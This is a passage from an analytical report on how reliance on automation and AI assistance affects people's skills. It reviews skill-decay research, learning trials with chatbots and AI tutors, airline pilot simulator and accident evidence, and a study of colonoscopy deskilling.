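If people lose the same share of their remaining skill each month, losing half in 6.5 months means losing about 10 percent a month. Under Gan and Gan's rule for slow training, an organisation that lost skill at that rate and needed a year to train people would have to start with more than three times the capability it required. Few organisations could maintain that much capability, so where training is slow, the reserve has to be people who keep practising.

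These rates are averages and may be too high for veterans, since many participants had only just learned the task. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results, found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations but no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

Vlasblom and colleagues' 2020 review, *Competence retention in safety-critical professions*, covers 40 articles, 39 on medicine and one on aviation, so it offers little evidence about control rooms or power plants. Most of the studies found that competence declined over time. How much people retained depended on the quality of their initial training, later practice, personal factors and the complexity of the task.

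In 23 of the articles, the reviewers found enough data to compare changes in performance over time. Novices who did not practise after their initial training declined faster than novices who did, and faster than people with mixed or little experience. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying, so a hospital that counted certificates would have overestimated how many still had the skills.

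### Why procedures fade before hand-eye skills

One explanation for the difference is repetition. A person who keeps an aircraft level makes perhaps hundreds of small corrections an hour, but carries out each step of an engine-restart procedure once. Schmidt proposed in 1975 that every movement strengthens a remembered link between the situation, the action and its result. An hour of continuous control therefore strengthens the skill far more than an hour of running through checklists. With enough repetition people reach what psychologists call the autonomous phase, in which they perform the task quickly and with little attention, but most trainees never reach it with a procedure.

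Another likely reason is that continuous control tasks provide cues for what to do next. If the nose of the aircraft drops, the pilot sees it on the display and pulls back, whereas finishing one step of a procedure often gives no clue to the next. Diagnosis is harder still, because faults are so rare that even people who work every day get little practice at recognising them. Learning new procedures can also interfere with the memory of earlier ones, especially when the two are similar.

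The evidence for this pattern is not entirely consistent. Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on continuous tasks (1.04) than on tasks with separate steps (0.71), the opposite of what earlier reviews reported. They suspected this was because most of their continuous tasks were also cognitive. The later meta-analysis of workplace training fit the pattern, with losses of 0.30 on continuous tasks and 0.44 on tasks with separate steps.

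Tatel also questions how researchers measure retention. People get a lot of practice while taking a test of continuous control, so part of their apparent retention may be fast relearning.

Bainbridge expected both manual control and diagnosis to decline without practice. The experiments suggest that manual control declines less than diagnosis and memory for procedures, which are the skills an organisation needs when a machine fails in an unfamiliar way.

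### Relearning

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The evidence goes back to psychologists who experimented on themselves in the early twentieth century. Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then retrained for 11 days to compare the two learning curves. Hill learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested how quickly the skill came back after 25 years and again after 50, when Hill was over 80. According to Tatel's account of these studies, the subjects could not match their old performance at first, but they relearned the skill in less time than they had taken to learn it.

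Since these studies had one or two subjects and simple tasks, they cannot show how long a control-room engineer would need to relearn the job. They suggest that an out-of-practice expert is more useful than a newcomer if there is time to retrain. If a supplier withdraws a product with three months' notice, former practitioners may be able to relearn most of what they need. In a failure like the one at NATS, where work had to resume within hours, relearning would have taken too long.

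How to interpret the trials of AI assistance also depends on whether the participants are veterans or newcomers, because a veteran who has stopped practising can relearn a skill that a newcomer never acquired.

### Trials in which AI assistance reduced learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a version of the language model GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions. A control group had no AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised scores by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent.

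The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the control group, while the tutor largely avoided this harm. Tsipursky (2026) points out in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the tutor did not significantly raise exam scores, despite greatly improving practice scores. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought that both tools worked. Bastani and colleagues assigned the two designs at random, so differences between students cannot easily explain why one did harm and the other did not.

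Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied something closer to learning on the job. They recruited 52 software developers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

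The developers who had used AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations. On average, the AI group did not finish significantly faster.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code does not work). Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI made more errors, a median of three compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them. Fixing some of these errors required understanding how Trio works. If this explanation is right, the assistant removed the part of the work that teaches people to check code, which is the skill they would need to supervise AI. The information scientist Kevin Crowston describes such workers as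 "borrowing skills from the AI" in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How the developer used the AI | Developers | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
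| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The developers who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI. Those who relied on the assistant for debugging were the slowest and learned the least. But the groups were very small, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been stronger programmers, or more interested in the library, and might have scored well anyway.

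*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online trials with 1,222 US adults, of whom 1,058 remained after exclusions. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the answers, so they could get a solution by typing a single word. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. The AI group solved 57 percent of them and the control group 74 percent. The AI group skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent in the control group.

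The researchers acknowledged a flaw in that comparison. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the AI could solve three without being able to do fractions. As a result, 97 percent of the AI group remained in the analysis, compared with 74 percent of the control group. In the second trial, they screened people with a test beforehand and gave the control group a sidebar that also disappeared. The gap shrank from 0.45 standard deviations to 0.20 (71 percent against 77 percent), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third trial, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap (76 percent against 89 percent) and more skipping in the AI group.

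The best estimate for fractions is therefore the smaller one, a modest effect after about a quarter of an hour. Even that could be slightly too high, because Liu and colleagues asked the control group not to use AI but could not watch them. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, also online, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. If some of Liu and colleagues' control group used a chatbot throughout, they would still have had help when the AI group lost it.

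The effect on persistence is a separate concern from the effect on skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers within seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds, so working unaided feels harder than before. A person who could do the work but gives up early is not much use as a fallback. However, participants were paid the same whatever they answered, and a nurse or an engineer in an emergency would have stronger reasons to keep trying.

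### Trials in which AI assistance improved learning

Other trials from 2026 found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Only half could use ordinary ChatGPT, and supervisors in the room checked that the students complied. All of them then took a test without AI, and about a week later they returned to take another test and write a second essay, also without AI.

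Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on the first test than the control group, which averaged 56.3 percent. A week after losing access to the AI, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead of the control group, which then averaged 50.0 percent. Graders also rated their second essays, written without AI, 0.24 standard deviations higher. These gains are modest, since 7.2 points is about a third of one question on a five-question test.

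The students with AI studied no longer than those without it, but they spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. They most often asked ChatGPT to explain a concept. Contractor and Reyes classified 61 percent of the AI users as working with the AI and 9 percent as having it do the work for them, while most of the rest did both. Those who had it do the work submitted better first essays, but they had lost this advantage when they wrote alone a week later.

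The largest of these trials lasted whole academic terms. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics, data analysis and optimisation. They asked instructors to design their own AI tools, with technical help. The instructors built practice tutors, coaching programs that answered questions with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools either immediately or a term later.

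On exams taken without AI, mostly supervised and on paper, the tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed individual students, and by 0.26 when they analysed whole classes. The class-level estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to large. Li and colleagues found no detectable change in student engagement or satisfaction.

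Li and colleagues attribute the gain to letting instructors design the tools. The trial cannot establish this, because it had no group that used AI designed by someone else. It also had no group whose instructors received the same encouragement and technical help to improve their courses without AI, so some of the gain may come from instructors rethinking their teaching. Contractor and Reyes found a gain of similar size with an ordinary chatbot, which suggests that a specially designed tool is not always necessary.

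Two further trials compared AI with good human teaching, a harder standard than no help. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors with only simple instructions produced gains within a quarter of a standard deviation of those from human tutors on material for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. In a physics trial by Kestin and colleagues, summarised in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), undergraduates learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from an active-learning class, at least when tested immediately.

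### Why the results differ

In all three trials that examined how people used a chatbot, those who left the work to it did worse when tested without it than those who used it for hints or explanations. This suggests that people learn from using AI when they use it to understand the work rather than to avoid it, but those who chose to leave the work to the chatbot may also have differed in other ways.

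People with access to the AI in Liu and colleagues' second trial chose how to use it, so comparisons between them can mislead. Those who used it for direct answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, and those who ignored it solved 89 percent. The control group, which had no AI, solved 77 percent. Ignoring the AI would not have improved anyone's grasp of fractions, so the 37 people who did so were probably more able or more motivated than average. Similar selection could account for some of the difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. Bastani and colleagues provide firmer evidence that being given answers hinders learning, because they randomly assigned which students had a tool that gave solutions.

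Incentives may also matter. Shen and Tamkin paid developers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Liu and colleagues paid people the same whether or not they solved anything. Contractor and Reyes told students that their task was to learn, and paid them partly based on how well they did. The university students in Li and colleagues' trial had exams to pass. People who expect a test have more reason to use AI as a tutor, rather than let it do the work, than people who only have to finish. Most employers reward finished work, so the trials that found losses may be a better guide to workplaces, though nobody has yet randomised the incentive while keeping the tool the same.

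Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same period to study, and students used the time they saved on writing to read. Outside an experiment, people may stop sooner instead. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and found that students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them. The study was not randomised. It relied on differences in how easily problems could be handed to a chatbot and in whether students worked under supervision. But it followed ordinary use for almost three years, much longer than any of the trials.

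### Beginners and experts

None of these trials tested experienced workers years after an AI took over their job. The participants were mostly school students, undergraduates or developers learning something new, and they had access to the AI for anything from a few minutes to a few terms. The adults in Liu and colleagues' trials had presumably learned fractions at school, but a drop in performance within 15 minutes more likely reflects missed practice or lower motivation than the decay of an old skill. Evidence on experienced workers has to come from other research, such as studies of doctors before and after their clinics began using AI.

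The trials may also understate how much newcomers lose with current tools, because participants consulted the assistants by chat, and composing a question requires some thought. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which carry out whole programming tasks with little human involvement. In their trial, only 4 of the 26 developers with AI handed everything over to it, as people normally do with an agent.

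A few experiments have tested how working adults perform after AI assistance ends, again with mixed results. Shen and Tamkin describe one by Wiles and colleagues in which AI enabled consultants without a technical background to do data science. The consultants could no longer do it without the AI, and the researchers compared the tool to an exoskeleton. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Cruces and colleagues in which adults with less education kept some of their improvement on a later task without AI.

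The experiment most relevant to dependence on a few experts is a study of patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026), which Contractor and Reyes also cite. After working with an AI drafting assistant, senior lawyers did better on unaided work, but junior lawyers did not. This may be because the seniors knew enough to recognise and remember what was good in a draft. If other professions show the same pattern, AI assistants could widen the gap between experts and newcomers, as Caosun and Aral's model predicts for some tools.

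## Airline pilots in simulators, accidents and surveys

Airline pilots have supervised machines for decades, and researchers have tested many who learned to fly before computers did most of the navigating. Unlike the trials on students, these tests can show how experienced people perform after years of working with automation. The automation in their cockpits follows explicit rules and is not AI. An autopilot holds a heading, altitude or speed, and a flight management computer steers the aircraft along a route that the pilots enter beforehand.

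People who use AI lose practice as pilots do, because they now watch a machine do work they used to do themselves. But an AI's work is often harder to check than an autopilot's. A pilot can compare the aircraft's altitude with the one the controller assigned, while a doctor reading an AI's diagnosis often has nothing so definite to compare it with. Airlines also regularly test their pilots in simulators, which few other employers do, so pilots may lose less skill than other workers would.

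The evidence from aviation mainly concerns the second step of the chain, the decline of unaided skill. The world has many qualified pilots, but when an autopilot disconnects over an ocean, only the two or three on board can take over.

### What sixteen 747 pilots could still do unaided

*The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, by Casner and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots spent about five hours in a simulator. The pilots worked for US airlines and had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. Another 747 pilot sat beside each of them and carried out any task they delegated, but did not give advice or point out mistakes.

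The researchers first tested hand-eye skills at three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot flew. At the middle level, the pilots moved the controls but followed a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, while an autothrottle set the engine power. At the lowest level, they flew using the basic instruments, without the autopilot or the flight director. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised that way.

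| Error while arriving near the airport | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| More than 10 knots from the assigned speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| More than 300 feet from the assigned altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |

The differences during the arrival were not statistically significant, and the few pilots who strayed from the final approach path noticed quickly and broke off the landing. The pilots had more trouble after a missed approach, when a pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. They strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the basic instruments, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. (These figures come from the paper's table, but its text has the two levels reversed.) Casner and colleagues described the pilots' hand-eye skills as rusty but largely intact.

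The researchers then took away the flight management computer and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons on the ground. All of them had learned this in their early training, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the radio correctly, and 15 reached the beacon. The errors came later in the approach. Four pilots failed to set the final course printed on the chart, and seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing. Three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading as they climbed away. Four pilots missed descents they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot avoided all of these errors.

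Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots still remembered the procedures for the radio equipment, since they could operate it. The pilots had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what comes next, which the computer normally does for them.

For the last test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments fail.

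| What failed | Pilots who remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Flew off altitude or heading, or triggered the stall warning | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot's own altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| The pilot's own heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| Every airspeed indicator | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they often failed to prevent the consequences. When the airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots came close to a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. At the first stall warning, 14 lowered the nose but only 5 added power. Half of the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times. Pilots who said their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because such training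 covers only a few familiar failures.

The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were not thinking about it 20 percent of the time when the autopilot was flying, and 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed reading was false (0.76). Mind wandering was not significantly correlated with errors in hand control.

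Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills as long as they follow along while the computer works. If so, supervisors of other machines might also keep some of their skill without taking the work back. But a correlation of 0.56 among 16 people has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the researchers measured attention and errors on the same day, so tiredness could have caused both daydreaming and mistakes. A better test would assign some pilots to follow the computer's work closely for several months, then compare them with pilots who had not.

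The study also has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it does not measure a decline directly. A decline is plausible because these pilots had flown about a quarter of their hours in aircraft without a flight management computer. Their successors may not have that background. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand control assumes thorough initial training and may not hold if airlines reduce that training. Bainbridge had the same concern about the operators who would follow the first generation.

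### Recent practice and precision

Other studies have found that practice clearly affects how well pilots fly by hand. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach flown by hand with only the basic instruments. They compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots make far fewer flights, and their approaches were less accurate. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

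*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the past month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. The airline rostered nearly all of them for the test, which avoids the problem that confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. Each pilot flew towards Munich in the early morning, and the researchers then disabled the autopilot. Seven of the captains (26 percent) and two of the first officers (7 percent) strayed further from the approach path than licensing standards allow. Nine failures are too few to establish a difference between the groups, but the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large as the first officers'.

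The captains were 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. The first officers had also practised hand flying in their last two simulator sessions, while the captains had worked mostly on operational decisions. The 2016 study partly addresses this problem by comparing pilots of the same rank on different fleets.

The 2014 study is also relevant to how skill becomes concentrated. The first officers were uniformly accurate, while the captains' accuracy varied widely. Of the 27 captains, 20 met the standard despite making so few landings.

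According to Haslbeck and colleagues, a 2010 study by Ebbatson and colleagues found that flying in the few weeks before the test mattered more for hand flying than a pilot's total career hours. Ebbatson expected the effect to be stronger among long-haul pilots, and the later studies tested that group.

These results are compatible with the 747 experiment, largely because the researchers measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, such as a course needle at the end of its scale. Haslbeck's teams measured small deviations throughout the approach, which can double before they would count as errors. Casner and colleagues also had almost no well-practised pilots for comparison, since 14 of their 16 pilots never flew on basic instruments alone. Without practice, pilots seem to lose precision first, while keeping enough control for an ordinary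 flight. They make more serious errors in navigation and diagnosis, which the approach tests hardly measured.

One earlier study is less reassuring about basic control. In 2010, the Flight Safety Foundation published results for 30 experienced US airline pilots who flew on basic instruments. On a scale where the regulator's standard was 4, they averaged 3.2 for take-offs and 2.4 for holding patterns, in which an aircraft flies a fixed loop while waiting. Holding patterns require a pilot to picture the aircraft's position, so the lower score fits the finding that cognitive skills suffer more. But the pilots were also below standard on take-offs, even though 80 percent said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet.

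### What accident investigators can attribute to lost skill

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. According to the final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigator, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up sharply, and within a minute the aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles at which it could fly normally. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it, and the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

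The BEA's findings on the crash point at least as much to a skill the co-pilots never had as to the loss of flying skill it is often used to illustrate. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The pilot flying had practised the airspeed procedure in a simulator four months earlier, but in a scenario set just after take-off, with no alarms. The BEA wrote that training did not make up for "the non-existence of manual flying at high altitude". This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling and needs a different remedy, because a refresher course cannot restore a skill the pilots were never taught.

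Crash investigators have only one crew to study and cannot rerun the flight with better-practised pilots. But the BEA had something close to a comparison group in 13 earlier cases where Airbus aircraft of the same family lost reliable airspeed in cruise. It found no sign that any of those crews had applied the correct procedure, and four did not recognise the problem. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, mostly because the pilots kept the aircraft steady or descended. Therefore, failing to use the procedure cannot by itself explain the crash, and the weakness was common among crews but had stayed hidden because the outcomes were good.

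The BEA identified many other contributing factors. The crew received no message that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. The flight director disappeared and reappeared several times, and may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was still stalled. The same ice had disabled the autopilot, corrupted the speed displays and removed some of the aircraft's automatic protections. This was in effect a common-cause failure, because the ice forced the pilots to take over and also deprived them of information they needed.

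The second often-cited accident happened in good weather on 6 July 2013, when a Boeing 777 hit a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* that the aircraft was too high and that the pilot selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and reduced the engines to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer controlled speed. None of the three pilots in a position to see the change noticed it. By the time they tried to climb away, the aircraft was below 100 feet and too slow.

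In the slides *Operational Factors*, an NTSB investigator wrote that the pilot was "experienced but lacked critical flying skills". Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and crews usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. But the pilot was also training on the 777 and, outside a simulator, had never before flown it on a visual approach without electronic guidance on the descent. The slides therefore do not establish whether the pilot had lost the skill or had never fully acquired it. Besides being short of practice, the crew were out of the loop, in the sense used earlier. The official cause also included poor monitoring of airspeed, which the NTSB attributed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

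Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that the NTSB ruled out the pilots' certification and qualification as factors. This is consistent with the investigator's remark, because a pilot can hold every required licence and still lack practice at a particular task. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to allow more hand flying in training and on ordinary flights.

To show that lost skill caused an accident, investigators would need evidence that the pilot could once do the task, and that the outcome would have been different if the pilot still could. Training records rarely show that the pilot once had the skill, because examiners mostly record a pass. Accident reports are better evidence of what a human fallback has to cope with, including surprise, misleading displays and very little time.

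### Fewer accidents and weaker pilots

Airline flying has become far safer as automation has spread over the decades. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit of the US aviation regulator, credits automation with a significant part of the improvement. Engines, collision warnings and training improved over the same period, so the trend cannot show how much automation contributed. The improvement is still a strong argument against removing automation to keep pilots in practice.

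However, the trend does not show that pilots have kept their skills. As an invented example, suppose that pilots who fly everything by hand lose control on one flight in a million. An autopilot then takes over and disconnects unexpectedly on one flight in 10,000. If pilots in full practice would lose control in one of every 2,000 such emergencies, the accident rate falls to one in 20 million flights. If lack of practice makes them ten times as likely to lose control, the rate is one in 2 million. Passengers would still be twice as safe as before, even though pilots had become much worse at handling an emergency. Gan and Gan's model has the same pattern, with fewer errors overall but more during an outage.

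In this example, comparing today's accident rate with the old one shows that the autopilot was worth having. Whether pilots should practise more depends on the cost of the practice and on a different comparison, between one accident in 2 million flights and one in 20 million. To make that comparison, regulators would need to know how well pilots fly without automation, which they have mostly not measured.

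### Attempts to get pilots flying by hand

Six months before the Asiana crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013). According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the FAA had seen "an increase in manual handling errors" in flight data. It warned that continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly.

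The alert was advisory. The business aviation association NBAA (2013) reported that the alert encouraged hand flying when workload was low, including in cruise outside RVSM airspace. RVSM airspace lies above 29,000 feet, where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically and airlines have to use the autopilot to keep them separated. The crew of Air France 447 lost control above that height, so pilots would have to practise for a similar emergency in a simulator.

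Three years later, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA had not determined whether the alert had increased hand flying. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of nine randomly selected airlines analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it allowed it in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, encountered.

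Training did not fill the gap. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand, and only 5 of the 19 training plans the auditors reviewed mentioned monitoring. The regular tests were also a poor measure of unaided skill, because the rules let pilots use automation during many of them. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to reduce the chance of a mistake.

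The FAA replied that its 2013 rule already required more training in hand flying. By 2019, airlines would have to train pilots in manual arrivals and departures, recovery from a stall, and loss of reliable airspeed, the skills needed in the two accidents. The auditors objected that the FAA had not shown that this would be enough practice. They also wanted airlines to have measures of how well pilots monitor, but the FAA agreed only to define pilots' monitoring duties. A later FAA alert (2022) refers airlines to the 747 experiment as related guidance.

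According to Halldale's *Training Highlights from ICAO A40*, Canada's regulator introduced a policy requiring pilots to demonstrate competence in hand flying at their annual proficiency checks. These checks give a regulator direct evidence of who can still fly by hand, provided that examiners record how well each pilot did and not just that the pilot passed.

International progress has been slow. In August 2019, a working paper submitted to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, called for recommendations on preserving hand-flying skills and for a permanent panel on training (ICAO, 2019). Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that an ICAO working group later concluded that many pilots rely too much on automation and lack fundamental hand-flying skills. The group blamed a lack of training and guidance to match the technology. A paper submitted to ICAO for its 2025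 Assembly cited concerns from the training panel's study about how automated and manual flight are treated. The panel was still reviewing dependence on automation in 2026, according to Straume (2026) in *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), which covers 22 or 23 airlines (it gives both numbers), suggests why advice alone has had limited effect. Thirty percent of respondents admitted to knowing little about how well their pilots flew by hand. The respondents were chief pilots and training managers, so the survey measures what airlines know about their pilots' skill rather than the skill itself. Some described pilots who avoided hand flying because the airline's data monitoring might flag a small deviation. Monitoring meant to detect unsafe flying may therefore discourage the practice that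 would make pilots safer.

Respondents also said that less experienced pilots practised hand flying less than experienced ones. The survey is too small to show how common this is, but if it is common, the skill will become concentrated in older pilots and be lost when they retire, much as Caosun and Aral's model predicts when beginners rely most on a tool. In a separate analysis of one airline outside Europe, 25 to 30 percent of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. The presenter called this poor technique, although the landings were not necessarily bad.

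### One pilot or two

Some proposals would reduce an airliner's crew to one pilot for at least part of the flight. The economic argument is that automation already does most of the flying, so the second pilot's salary buys little on a normal day. Ewing reports in *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills* that the Air Line Pilots Association strongly opposes the idea on safety grounds and wants pilots to fly by hand regularly throughout their careers. The union has an interest in keeping pilots' jobs, but its safety argument may still be right.

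The second pilot is spare human capacity, which looks wasteful until something fails. A lone pilot is a single point of failure. If that pilot falls ill, the aircraft depends on its automation or on help from the ground, and either could be unavailable.

The 747 experiment gives a rough idea of what a second pilot contributes, because the person in the other seat did not point out mistakes. Seven of the 16 pilots, or 44 percent, misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. If two pilots each misjudged it independently 44 percent of the time, both would do so on 19 percent of flights. The actual benefit would be smaller, since two pilots with the same training and displays tend to make the same mistakes. At San Francisco, three pilots missed the same change of mode. A second pilot therefore helps most when recently practised and actively checking, and much less when just watching the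 autopilot.

Removing the second pilot would also affect the supply of future captains. First officers learn by flying beside someone more experienced, and they already get little practice flying by hand on long flights. An airline without first officers would need another way to train captains, and those captains would need more unaided skill than today's because no second pilot could make up for their weaknesses.

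## Doctors and call-centre workers tested without the AI

Doctors who perform colonoscopies have worked with AI for several years, and many still do some procedures without it. Researchers can therefore compare the same doctors' unaided performance before and after the AI was introduced. Like the pilot studies, this evidence bears on the second step of the chain, in which unaided performance falls.

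In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while drawing the camera back out. The doctor looks for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Computer-aided detection software uses AI to analyse the video during the procedure and mark suspected polyps on the screen. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent.

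The detection rate is an imperfect test of skill because it also depends on what share of patients have adenomas. A clinic that starts seeing healthier patients will have a lower rate even if its doctors are as good as ever.

### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced the AI software in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many procedures without it. The researchers compared unaided procedures in the three months or so before the AI arrived with those in the three months or so after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic, when the doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done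 more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4 percent). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

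On days when the AI was running, however, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, less than the 28.4 percent they had found unaided a few months earlier. In an earlier randomised trial, this software raised detection by about 20 percent in relative terms. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, the assisted rate should therefore have been about 34 percent (28.4 × 1.2). Even if the software had added nothing, the rate should have been about 28 percent, though the difference between that and 25.3 percent is small enough to be chance.

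Whatever lowered detection therefore seems to have affected the days with AI as well. A change in the patients would lower both rates. A loss of skill could too, but only if the AI failed to make up for what the doctors missed. Budzyń and colleagues favour loss of skill as the explanation, and suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined from using it. Zhou objects that nobody can judge this without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

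The mix of patients may have changed during the study. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. For 37 percent of the unaided procedures, the researchers did not know why the patient had come. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou notes could strongly affect detection.

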